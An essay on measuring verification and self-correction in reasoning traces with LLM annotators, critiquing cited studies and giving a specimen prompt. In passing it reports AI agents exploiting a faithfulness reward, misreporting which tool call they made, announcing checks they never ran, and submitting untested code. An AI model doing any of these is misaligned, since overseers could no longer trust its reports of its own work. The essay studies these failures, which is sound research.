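Because language models sample their output, a second run may give a different list. Five runs of LOT with different random seeds, on the same two models and benchmark, produced 93 traits, which fell into 17 clusters. Eleven clusters contained traits from at least four of the five runs, and only one cluster came from a single run. In the first five updates, many traits appeared in just one or two runs, so stopping early would have given a more arbitrary list.

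These results are encouraging, but all five runs used Llama to propose the traits, and changing the proposing model is a stricter test. Gao and colleagues had three models extract behaviors from the same five papers and reported agreement scores between 0.67 and 0.70, which suggests that the extracted behaviors depend a fair amount on the model.

The same name can also mean different things in two induced lists, as it can in borrowed codebooks. The more useful comparison is to label the same traces with both lists and check whether the trend holds under both. The same problem arises when people revise a taxonomy. *Maat* (2026) omits how often each MAST failure occurs to avoid mixing figures from different revisions of the taxonomy.

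### Testing the labels

In both LOT and *The CoT Encyclopedia*, the model that proposed the categories also applied them. If that model mistakes a confident restatement for a check, it can propose a category based on the mistake and then repeat the mistake when labeling traces. LOT's accuracy is only limited evidence against this error, because a misread habit can still distinguish two models if one has it more often. Llama also receives both traces of a pair together when it records which behaviors are present, so a label may partly reflect the contrast between them. A cleaner test would have a different model or a person apply the written definitions to one trace at a time, without knowing which checkpoint produced it.

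Asking people whether a model's analysis seems reasonable is a much weaker test. Lee and colleagues report that people approved of their method's output in 92–97% of cases, against 51% for an analysis using the four fixed behaviors. But each of the four people judged a different set of 25 responses, so the study can't show whether two of them would agree. They also judged finished analyses, and people may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

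Gao and colleagues had people assign labels independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people first reached 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for subactions on a practice batch. After about an hour and a half of discussion and some new boundary rules, they reached 0.87 and 0.72 on 20 new sentences from papers. Passages from real traces were harder:

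| Level | Two people, 90 passages | People and a model, 36 passages | Three models, 523 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Subaction | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The last column uses a version of kappa for three annotators and includes only passages that all three models picked out, so it leaves out disagreements about where a behavior occurs. Even so, at the leaf level the models agree fairly well with each other on categories that people can barely apply consistently. The models may share a reading of the definitions that the people don't, and comparing only models would not have revealed how little the people agree.

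Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparing agents by their main actions in the settings they sampled, but that finer uses need more validation. That seems right. The mix of actions differed far more between agents than between repeated samples from the same agent, but the finer findings are less certain. For example, the team noticed a coding agent that recognized it couldn't test its work and submitted it anyway, then found this pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the pattern depends on leaf labels.

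A training study using Act-ONOMY could therefore defend a claim about evaluating in general more easily than one about a leaf category such as "self-correcting a step". But the broad category can also include evaluation that the agent only proposes. In the run where the team first noticed the pattern, the agent wrote that "it would be prudent to test that the changes have the desired effect". The annotator labeled this as evaluating, although the agent never ran the test.

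## Choosing the unit, the context and the wording of the annotation prompt

A team with a codebook still has to decide how much text each label covers and what context to give the annotator model. These choices go into the annotation prompt, and they can change the measured rate of a behavior even if its definition stays the same.

### What the annotator counts

The simplest option is to label whether a behavior appears anywhere in the trace, yes or no. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different instruction in front of every problem. The instructions called for step-by-step reasoning, a plan, code, relevant knowledge or examples. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each response contained each of the five.

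A person can check a yes/no label quickly, but the label doesn't show how many times a behavior occurs in a response. If most responses already contain the behavior, the share that do also can't rise much. The untrained model, for example, already reasoned step by step in 711 of 811 responses (88%).

GPT-4.1-mini instead returned a count per response for the four behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues. Counts capture repetition, but they are hard to audit. If the annotator reports five checks and a reader finds three, the reader can't tell which two are extra.

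Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced Critique-GRPO in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They had GPT-4o count six behaviors in correct responses to questions that the model had failed before reinforcement learning, but they scored each behavior's "contribution" only by the share of these responses that contained it. Planning scored high and self-reflection low, so they conclude that spontaneous self-reflection does little to solve problems. But a habit that appears in every response would score 100% even if it never helped, while a check would score only 5% if it appeared in one response in twenty and corrected the answer each time. GPT-4o also judged whether each behavior had contributed to the right answer, but the scores don't use those judgments.

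The segment is a finer unit. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B split each trace wherever the kind of thinking changed. The model then labeled each segment with one of the six categories in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating or creating. The researchers chose segments over sentences because one act of thinking can span several sentences, though they acknowledge that segments are less uniform.

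Where the annotator cuts the trace matters because the results are shares of segments. One of their example traces ends with a double-check of Thursday's revenue, then Friday's, then the difference, with a short confirmation after each. The prompt requires a new segment after every completed operation, even if the next one is of the same type, so this passage could be three evaluating segments. An annotator that treats it as one operation would record only one. If the rest of the trace had nine segments and no other evaluation, evaluating would make up 25% of the segments in the first case and 10% in the second.

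Two people labeled 1,633 of these segments, and their labels closely matched Llama's. This comparison didn't test the segment boundaries, which one author checked by inspecting 50 samples. The agreement is good evidence that Llama can distinguish evaluating from applying, but it doesn't show that the shares are stable.

Repetition can also distort shares. Phi-4-reasoning often ended its traces by repeatedly restating its answer and the required format, and 28.4% of its segments were labeled remembering, against 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Evaluating made up 12.7% of Phi-4-reasoning's segments and 18.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. Leaving out the remembering segments narrows that gap from 5.9 points to 3.4. Weighting segments by length instead corrects for how finely a trace is split, because a check cut into three segments keeps the same share of the tokens. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used token shares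 to predict whether an answer was right and segment shares to compare models.

The last option is for the annotator to quote the exact words that show each behavior. The table applies all these units to the worked trace from the first section, in which the model gets 467, writes a check that crashes, fixes the code, gets 401 and then corrects its formula.

| Unit | Verification | Tool-driven self-correction |
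|---|---|---|
| Yes or no per trace | Yes | Yes |
| Count per trace | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Count reduced to once per trace | 1 | 1 |
| Share of turns | 1 or 2 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 |
| Share of segments, by kind of thinking | 2 or 3 of 6 are evaluating | No such label |
| Quoted spans | 1 or 2 quotes | 1 or 2 quotes |

The segment row is based on six segments: calculating 467, writing the check, repairing the code, finding the fault in the formula, recalculating and answering. Writing the check and finding the fault both count as "evaluating". The repair could be labeled "applying" or treated as part of the check.

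For most training studies, quotes are the best choice. A team can turn them into a yes/no label, a count or a share of turns without running the annotator again, and a reader can see exactly what the annotator labeled.

### Mistakes that show up in the totals

Checking the totals can reveal labeling problems that don't show up in individual labels. Taveekitworachai and colleagues labeled responses to four benchmarks with a total of 811 questions, and ran each evaluation once. A yes/no label should therefore apply to at most 811 responses per model. But for the untrained model instructed to list examples, the published total for step-by-step reasoning is 1,304. The totals for the code and knowledge instructions also exceed 811. Either these conditions had more responses than the others or some responses were labeled more than once.

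This affects the paper's conclusion that training tends to reduce the four behaviors compared with prompting alone. Under the three instructions with impossible totals, the combined count of the four behaviors fell sharply after training, for example from 3,756 to 1,697 for the instruction to list examples. Under the other two instructions, it fell from 1,789 to 1,547 for one and rose from 2,424 to 2,603 for the other. Much of the apparent reduction could therefore come from extra responses. Dividing each count by the number of responses labeled would show how much.

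The same paper swaps the titles of its prompts for subgoal setting and backward chaining. The results may be swapped too. For the untrained model, they show 1,707 instances of backward chaining and only 9 of subgoal setting, yet GPT-4.1-mini found a plan in 652 of the 811 responses. The prompt for plans gives "First I will factor this... then I will check for..." as an example, which would also count as subgoal setting. It's hard to see how 652 responses could contain plans like that but only nine subgoals. If the results are swapped, the paper's most prominent behavior is subgoal setting rather than backward chaining.

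Teams can catch this kind of mistake by running each prompt on a few passages written to contain only one obvious behavior. For example, a passage that works backward from the target should get only the backward chaining label.

### What the annotator sees

Labels for tool use depend heavily on context. An annotator given only turn 2 of the worked trace gets a variable assignment and a line of code. It needs the interpreter's NameError to recognize a repair, and the 467 from turn 1 to recognize that turn 3 replaces a wrong answer. The safest default is to provide the question and the whole trace, with the model's text clearly marked off from the tool's. If the training system shortened a long tool output before passing it to the policy, the annotator should get the shortened version, since the policy could not respond to text it never received.

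When whole traces are too long to give the annotator, a team might provide only the current turn and the 4,000 tokens before it. This is reasonable for short traces, but if the policy writes longer turns as training goes on, the same window covers fewer of them. The annotator would then miss more of the errors that prompted corrections, and measured self-correction could fall even if the policy corrected itself just as often.

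Whether to show the annotator the right answer is a harder choice. Zhang and colleagues included it in their prompt, which makes sense if the annotator has to judge whether a behavior helped. The answer can also help the annotator recognize an error, but it may influence labels that should not depend on correctness.

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a trace in which Qwen3-8B was asked to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4), which is 0.09. The model reversed the subtraction and got −0.09. It then confirmed −0.09 with a trigonometric identity and again with approximate values, but both checks used the reversed expression. Both count as verification under most definitions. An annotator that knows the answer is wrong might still dismiss them, much as Zhang and colleagues describe the model's self-reflection here as redundant and ineffective.

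Suppose a policy checks its work in 60% of traces throughout training, and the annotator dismisses a third of the checks in traces with wrong answers. As the share of right answers grows from 30% to 70%, the measured rate of checking rises from 46% to 54%, only because accuracy rose. It's better to label behaviors without giving the annotator the answer and, if the study needs it, judge their usefulness in a separate call.

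The annotator also shouldn't know which checkpoint or training condition produced a trace, and removing the model's name may not be enough. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained each model to put its work inside tags such as "plan" or "code". If the tags remain in the text, the annotator can infer from them which behavior to expect. GPT-4.1-mini found plans in 759 responses from the model trained to plan and 741 from the one trained to reason step by step. Even a slight tendency to say yes on seeing a plan tag could explain that difference. The model trained to write code often reasoned in prose and then filled its code tags with a comment that no code was needed. GPT-4.1-mini reported code in 602 of its responses, and reading some of them would help estimate how many contain only such a comment.

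### Wording, and how many labels to request at once

Small differences in wording can change what a label covers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues used a verification prompt that tells the annotator to find places where the response "explicitly checks the current result", but its examples include implicit checks such as "This works!". An annotator that follows the definition closely will count fewer checks than one that follows the examples. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by stating that explicit and implicit checks both count, as do checks of intermediate results.

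Examples also need to suit the task. Gandhi and colleagues' prompts illustrate each behavior with the Countdown number game, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept these examples for competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. An annotator shown "25 is not equal to 22" may not recognize a chemist's check that a reaction conserves charge. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also suggest that the scheme may not transfer well to models trained in new ways. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues wrote separate examples for mathematics, logic and grammar, which takes more work but probably gives fairer labels within each task.

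A team can measure the effect of wording by writing three or four versions of the prompt intended to mean the same thing and applying each to the same early and late traces. If the measured rate of verification rises from 20% to 30% under one version and from 35% to 45% under another, the wording affects the rate but not the increase. If the increase disappears under one version, the team should find out which passages changed labels before claiming a trend.

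The number of labels per call also matters. Taveekitworachai and colleagues used nine prompts per response, one for each behavior. This keeps the judgments separate, but the annotator reads the trace nine times, and two prompts can label the same passage. Zhang and colleagues put all six behaviors in one prompt, which uses far fewer tokens for long traces and lets the annotator compare the labels.

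A prompt that covers several labels needs a boundary rule for each pair that could overlap, or explicit permission to assign both. In one prompt used with GPT-4o, the example of backtracking includes "let's try another method", and an example of anticipation is "Let's try a different approach...". The prompt has no rule for choosing between the two labels or for using both, so GPT-4o could move instances from one to the other without any change in the traces.

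### Answers that don't fit the format

A program has to read the annotator's answer, so the prompt needs to specify its format. Taveekitworachai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini put each count between tags and dropped the responses whose labels the program couldn't read, which were under 0.05% of the total.

Longer outputs can fail in more ways. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues required Llama to copy the entire trace word for word, segment by segment. A program can then check for skipped text by joining the segments and comparing them with the original. But a 10,000-token trace requires more than 10,000 tokens of output, and the copy will be incomplete if it exceeds the annotator's output limit.

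Many systems can restrict a model's output to a fixed structure, such as a list with named fields. This prevents most formatting errors, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. It can hide uncertainty if the annotator must choose a label when none fits, so the structure should allow "none" and "unclear".

If an answer is still invalid after a retry, the team should record it as missing rather than as zero. Suppose 50% of late traces contain a check and the annotator fails on 8% of them, mostly long ones. If failures count as "no check" and are equally common in traces with and without checks, the measured rate is 46%. Dropping the failures would give the right rate here, but not if long traces are more likely to contain a check than short ones. Reporting the failure rate for each checkpoint lets readers calculate the range of possible true rates. With 8% missing and checks in half of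 the rest, the true rate must lie between 46% and 54%.

### Searching for keywords instead

Keyword search avoids invalid answers, but its counts are a poor substitute for labels because it counts phrases even where the behavior they suggest is absent. In the trace about arcsines, for example, Qwen3-8B writes "Wait" and then starts an ordinary square root calculation. Elsewhere in the trace, it writes "Let me check" and only introduces two new symbols.

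A keyword search would also count some real checks twice. When the model checks its value for a cosine, it first repeats the algebra and then compares decimals. A reader would count two checks, but the passage contains "wait" twice and "check" twice, so a search for both words would count four.

Adding keywords to a search can catch checks it would otherwise miss, but it also creates more false matches. For example, "Too high!" and "That isn't 32" are both checks, but a search for "too" and "isn't" would also find many sentences that aren't checks.

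Style is a bigger problem for claims about training, because reinforcement learning can make a policy write "wait" more often without checking more often, or stop writing the word while still checking. A trend in keyword counts is good evidence about the policy's vocabulary, but to treat it as evidence about behavior, a team would have to show that the keywords indicate the behavior about as reliably at late checkpoints as at early ones.

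Some teams may want to filter by keyword, so that the language model reads only passages containing one. This saves money but limits what the annotator can find. If the keywords match 80% of checks and the annotator correctly labels 90% of those, the combination finds 72%. If the policy's style changes and the keywords match only 60%, the combination finds 54%, and verification seems to fall by a quarter even if the policy checks its work as often as before.

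Keyword searches are more useful as a comparison for the annotator's labels. A team can run both methods on the same traces and read a few dozen passages where they disagree. The annotator may have missed the passages that only the keyword search found, and it may have read too much into the ones that only it flagged. The team should also read some passages that neither method flagged, since both may miss the same cases.

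### A specimen prompt

This prompt covers two behaviors in mathematical traces with a code interpreter. A fuller version would add the other labels and more examples from the tasks being studied.

```
1. You will read a math problem and one attempt to solve it. Text marked
   POLICY was written by the model under study. Text marked TOOL was
   returned by a code interpreter. Label only POLICY text.

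2. VERIFICATION: testing a result already reached against a condition in
   the problem, a second method or a tool's output.
   Counts: "467 seems high, so I'll count them with code."
   Does not count: calculating a result for the first time, or writing
   "wait" or "check" without testing anything.
   If a check crashes and is run again, record it once, where it began.

3. SELF-CORRECTION: repairing an earlier error after a tool's output
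   revealed it. The error may be in the code or in the mathematics.
   Does not count: rewriting code that already worked.

4. For each instance, give the turn, the label and the shortest exact
   quote that shows it. One passage may have both labels.

5. Use UNCLEAR if you cannot decide. If there are no instances, return
   an empty list.

6. Return only a list in this form:
   [{"turn": 1, "label": "VERIFICATION", "quote": "..."}]
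```

Item 1 lets the annotator use the tool's output as context without labeling it. The last line of item 2 determines whether the crashed check in the worked trace counts once or twice, and item 3 whether repairing the NameError counts at all. Another team could reasonably choose different rules, as long as it writes them down and applies them at every checkpoint. The prompt leaves out the right answer and anything that would identify the checkpoint.

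For the worked trace, the annotator should return three records:

```
[{"turn": 1, "label": "VERIFICATION",
  "quote": "let me check this another way"},
 {"turn": 2, "label": "SELF-CORRECTION", "quote": "limit = 1000"},
 {"turn": 3, "label": "SELF-CORRECTION",
  "quote": "333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401"}]
```

A program can then confirm that each quote appears in the policy's text in the stated turn, and reject any that the annotator invented or took from the tool's output. It can't confirm that the label is right. In the first quote, for instance, the policy only says it will check something, and it could write that without doing the check.

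## Separating checks that are announced from checks that are carried out

A stated check is text that announces a check, such as "let me verify". A performed check is work that could have exposed an error. A trace can contain either one without the other, and the invented passages below show both cases. In them, a model playing the Countdown game has to reach 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4.

| Combination | What the model writes |
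|---|---|
| Stated and performed | "Let me verify: 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. Yes." |
| Stated but not performed | "Let me verify. Yes, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 works." |
| Performed but not stated | "(30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Done." |
| Neither | "The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4." |

The phrase "let me verify" is weak evidence of a check because a policy can write it without checking anything. Outcome rewards raise the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so training can reinforce the phrase whether or not a check follows. Suppose half of all traces contain an actual check, and the phrase appears in 70% of those traces and 50% of the rest. Then 58% of traces with the phrase contain a check, compared with 38% of traces without it.

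### Checking without words

Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen's wording change during training. At first it wrote comments on its failed attempts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one candidate after another until it found the right answer, without writing out its evaluations.

This matters for their verification counts because the prompt for GPT-4o-mini illustrated verification with sentences like "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". An annotator that follows such examples closely might count four checks in an early trace where the policy rejects four candidates explicitly, and none in a late trace where it rejects the same four without writing that down. Measured verification would fall to zero even though the policy was still rejecting wrong candidates.

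In Countdown, researchers can test whether a policy that silently tries candidates is checking them, because a program can calculate the value of every candidate. If the policy moves on after nearly every wrong candidate and stops at nearly every right one, it must be comparing them with the target somehow. If it often stops at wrong candidates or continues past right ones, it may just be listing combinations. Most mathematics problems don't state the answer in the question, so the annotator has to look for other signs of checking, such as a second calculation of the same quantity.

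The simplest fix is to give stated and performed checks separate labels and report both rates. If stated checks fall from 60% of traces to 30% while performed checks stay at 45%, the policy is checking its work as often as before and has only changed how it writes.

### Labeling the work

An annotator can identify a performed check by answering four questions about a passage:

1. What claim is under test? The annotator quotes a result that the policy already had.
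2. What operation did the policy carry out? This could be a substitution, a recalculation or a tool call.
3. Could the operation have come out differently if the claim were wrong?
4. What did the policy do with the result? It may have kept the claim, changed it or ignored the result.

A passage counts as a performed check if it contains a claim and an operation that tests the claim, and the operation could have given a different result. What the policy did next belongs in a separate field, since a policy can carry out a good check and then not act on the result.

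In the worked trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the claim is 467 and the operation is the code that counts the numbers directly. The count differed from 467, so the model changed its answer. To record this, the example prompt in the previous section would need to request two quotes, one of the announcement, if there is one, and one of the operation.

Finding the claim being checked may require reading far back in the trace. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a model's solution to a counting problem, in which the model writes "Correct" after almost every line, including "824 - 55 = 769". If the model had already reached 769, this line recalculates it and could have given a different result. If the model is subtracting for the first time, there is no earlier result to check, and "Correct" adds nothing.

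The hardest question is whether an operation could have given a different result, because the answer depends on the kind of error. In the trace about arcsines from the previous section, both checks started from the reversed subtraction, so they could have exposed a slip in the later arithmetic but not the reversal. They are performed checks, but narrow ones. A codebook also needs a rule for bare repetition, such as "25 + 30 = 55. Double-checking, 25 + 30 = 55." A model could produce the second equation by copying the first, so it seems reasonable to require either some intermediate work or a different method.

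### What a tool log can confirm

Tool use makes much of this separation easier. If a policy substitutes its answer into an equation in Python, runs an assertion (a line of code that stops with an error if a condition is false) or searches a second time, the log records the operation and its result, so a program can confirm both without an annotator's judgment. In the worked trace, the log alone places the performed check in turn 2 rather than turn 1.

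*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives rules for labeling verification by command-line agents. An action counts as verification only if the agent already has a candidate solution and actively obtains external evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Examples include running tests, compiling the finished program, querying a service and deliberately inspecting an output file. Debugging before a candidate exists doesn't count, and neither do unsupported statements such as "looks correct". A narrow check counts, but only for the property it tests.

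These rules count a step as a check only if there is already a candidate answer to test, which affects how to interpret a change in the rate of checks. An early policy might solve problems by hand and confirm the answers with code, while a later one goes straight to code. The later policy would have fewer checks under these rules, which seems right because its code produces the first answer rather than testing one. But a report that gave only the falling rate would make the later policy sound more careless than it is.

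Annotators should also read the tool call, not just the policy's description of it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its call specified Ashburn. The paper proposes comparing the agent's account with logs the agent can't modify, looking for calls that don't match or that appear in only one of the two. Reinforcement learning systems usually run the tools themselves, so researchers already have an independent log.

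*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a similar instruction to a language model that audits agents. The auditor has to find the tool call that supports each claimed verification, confirm that it returned relevant data and check that the data support the claim. The instructions also include the reminder that "printing is not executing", as a warning about agents that write and refine a task description but never make the call.

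A log alone can't show that a check was any good. Suppose the policy in the worked trace had run `assert answer > 0`. The assertion passes for 467, but it would also pass for 466 or 401. Researchers can detect this automatically by replacing the policy's answer with a few plausible alternatives and running the code again. If every alternative passes, the check can't distinguish the policy's answer from them. However, this test misses checks that repeat the policy's mistake. The line `assert answer == 333 + 200 - 66` uses the same faulty formula, so it accepts only 467 and rejects the right answer. Someone still has to read the check to notice that.

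### Searches that the policy doesn't use

With a search engine, the log confirms that a second search took place, but it doesn't show whether the policy took any notice of the results. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured this for several search agents trained with reinforcement learning. They divided each trace into reasoning, queries, retrieved text and the final answer, and tested three connections:

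- Think-Search faithfulness asks whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each pair, and a smaller model trained to recognize when one text implies another gave a second score.
- Information-Think faithfulness asks whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this too.
- Think-Answer faithfulness asks whether the last block of reasoning supports the final answer. The main measure simply looks for the answer's text in that block.

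These are the results on Natural Questions, a benchmark of general factual questions, using Claude's scores for the first two connections and the text search for the last:

| Agent | Correct answers | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| ReSearch (base) | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
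| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% |

The two versions of Search-R1 answer almost equally well, but the one with an added reward for following the output format rarely uses what it finds. Zhou and colleagues read its traces and found that it often went straight from the retrieved text to another query without reasoning about the documents, and tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns. An annotator that counted every repeated search as verification would give this agent a high score. Under the four questions above, the searches are real operations, but many test no claim and don't affect what the agent writes next.

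The Information-Think label is also worded inconsistently. Its definition requires a valid summary or deduction from the retrieved text, but the question in the prompt is only whether the model "considers" the text. In one trace, an agent looking for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband retrieved a document naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, then wrote that it had no information about her husband. Zhou and colleagues call this unfaithful, but an annotator could fairly say that the agent had considered the document and misread it. Such cases may not be common, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels matched 87 of the 100 that one of the researchers assigned by hand.

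The team then added Information-Think faithfulness to the reward. This raised average faithfulness across seven benchmarks from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%, which they attribute to the policy learning to exploit the reward. They measured faithfulness with the same small model that had supplied the reward. A policy can learn to produce outputs that this model scores as faithful without becoming more faithful, so a separate annotator would give better evidence that the behavior had changed.

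### Checks that confirm an answer and checks that change it

Two studies of mathematical reasoning examine what models' reflections accomplish. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and a program to mark each candidate right or wrong. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

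Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 points. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted candidate answers and judged 94% correct.

This method is well suited to studying unannounced checks, because a recalculation produces a new candidate whether or not the model announces it. But it also counts repetition as reflection. If a model writes "the answer is 32" and then "so we get 32", the method counts two candidates and one confirmatory reflection, even though the model checked nothing. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a performed check finds no error. The method also leaves out any checks before the first candidate.

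Long and colleagues used GPT-5 to label individual steps in traces from four models on four benchmarks. GPT-5 first classified each step as reflective or not, then classified each reflective step as a "rethink" of the strategy or a "recheck" of an earlier result, and finally labeled whether each recheck confirmed the result or found an error. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the result. A human expert independently labeled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert identified 54 rechecks that found an error, and GPT-5 identified 47 of those.

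That is good agreement, but it only covers steps that GPT-5 had already labeled reflective. To qualify, a step needed explicit language about the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check", so a step that only recalculated an earlier result did not count. This filter would exclude the silent checks that Gandhi and colleagues describe, and the human comparison could not show how many were missing. Labeling a random sample of all steps, including those GPT-5 excluded, would show that.

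A check can only correct an error if there is one, so as a policy's first answers improve, the share of corrective checks falls even if the policy catches errors as well as before. These studies therefore don't show that most checking is wasted, though Long and colleagues come close to saying so when they call it "overused". A better measure for comparing checkpoints is the share of wrong answers that the policy goes on to correct, which researchers can calculate from Kang and colleagues' categories.

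Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of training on traces with more reflection. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points, and later reflections for only 0.3. This was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may work differently. Even so, when checking and accuracy rise together, the extra checks may not be what is catching the errors.

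### Real checks that make no difference

Even a well-designed check may have no effect if the model has already settled on its answer. The trace would look the same either way, so only an intervention, such as altering or removing part of the reasoning, can show whether the check mattered. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers earlier in a trace and left a correct self-verification step in place. In one example the model followed that step and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the step and answered wrongly. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix this. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks.

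Long and colleagues built a system that inserted an instruction to move on whenever a model began a recheck resembling past ones that had no effect. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so the suppressed checks were mostly unnecessary. But the system chose those checks because they looked ineffective, so the result is little evidence about the checks it left alone. Kang and colleagues used a broader rule that stopped the reasoning after a few plausible candidate answers. It reduced token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, which suggests that at least some of the later reflection was useful.

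## Deciding whether tool feedback caused a correction

A policy can fix a mistake right after reading a tool's output even if the output had nothing to do with the fix. It may have found the mistake earlier, or it may rewrite most of its code whatever the tool returns. An annotator who labels a correction tool-driven is claiming that the tool's output caused it, and needs more evidence for that than an error followed by a fix.

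### Four parts of a tool-driven correction

1. **An earlier error.** The policy wrote code, a calculation, a query or a claim that was wrong.
2. **A tool return that bears on the error.** The return is whatever the tool sent back, such as an error message, a number or a page of search results. It has to come after the error.
3. **A later change that addresses the error.** The change doesn't have to lead to a right final answer.
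4. **Evidence linking the change to the return.** The policy may cite the return, or change exactly what the return pointed to without having questioned it before.

The worked trace from the first section contains two such corrections. In turn 2, the NameError identifies the undefined variable, and the model defines it. In turn 3, the tool's result of 401 contradicts the model's 467, and the model corrects a formula it had not reconsidered until then.

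Several similar-looking events lack one of the parts:

| What happens | What is missing | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes "467 is wrong, because multiples of 15 shouldn't count at all", then runs code that returns 401 | The link, since the policy found the error before the return | Self-correction, confirmed by a tool |
| After a NameError, the policy submits the same code again | A change | Blind retry |
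| A search times out, and the same query works a moment later | An error by the policy | Transient tool failure |
| Code returns a right value, and the policy rewrites it more neatly | An error by the policy | Rewrite after a clean output |

A codebook also needs rules for less obvious cases. If the policy writes "467 seems high, so I'll count them with code", it has expressed doubt without identifying an error, so it seems reasonable to call the later correction tool-driven. If a revision removes one exception and causes another, the policy has corrected the original error and made a new one. If the policy changes five things at once and one happens to work, the annotator should look for evidence that the policy was responding to the tool's message, and use "unclear" if there is none.

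### What logs can settle

| Part | Evidence in the log | What the annotator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier error | An exception, or an exit code that signals failure | Whether code that ran without an exception was wrong |
| Relevant return | The error message and line number | Whether an ordinary output contradicts something the policy wrote |
| Later change | A comparison of the old and new code | Whether the change repairs the error or only hides it |
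| Link | The order of events | Whether the policy already knew about the error, and whether the change fits the return |

Rerunning code can settle some of the remaining cases. If the original code fails once but then works unchanged under the same conditions, the failure was probably transient. Running the revised code shows whether the exception is gone, but not whether the repair is good, because a policy can remove an exception by deleting the line that caused it or by making Python ignore the error.

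A search for exceptions would find the correction in turn 2 of the worked trace but miss the one in turn 3, where the code ran normally. *ToRL* reports that the share of executed code that ran without errors rose steadily during training. If the policy's remaining mistakes are mostly mathematical, a search for exceptions will find fewer and fewer of them as training continues.

### Two claims based on examples

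*ReTool* describes code self-correction as an ability that emerged during reinforcement learning, and supports this with a single trace. The policy calls a function named `greedy`, gets a NameError, writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and adds the definition. This trace has all four parts, but one example can't show that corrections became more common. The policy had already learned to use the interpreter from fine-tuning on worked examples, so the natural baseline is how often that fine-tuned model made such repairs. The paper doesn't report how many repairs either model made.

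Its training curves show that by the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the average amount of code had grown almost fivefold. In responses with right answers, the last piece of code ran successfully almost every time. A policy that repairs its code would produce this result, but so would one whose code works on the first attempt. Comparing the first and last pieces of code in each response would help distinguish the two.

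*ToRL* also relies on two examples from late in training. In one, the policy gets a TypeError and rewrites its code, which then runs. In the other, it solves a problem by hand, finds that its code disagrees, and corrects the solution. The default setting allowed only one tool call per response and the system ignored any later code, so the log would contain no evidence that a repair worked. The TypeError example needs at least two calls, so it must come from a run with a higher limit.

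### SimpleTIR's three patterns

Xue and colleagues went further and counted. They describe three patterns in traces from their model, SimpleTIR-32B. In cross validation, the model obtains a result in more than one way and compares the results. In progressive reasoning, it builds up an answer over several pieces of code. In error correction, its code fails and it writes a new version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read traces from this model and from ReTool, and answered yes or no for each pattern:

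| Pattern | ReTool | SimpleTIR-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive reasoning | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| Cross validation | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Error correction | 25.8% | 38.0% |

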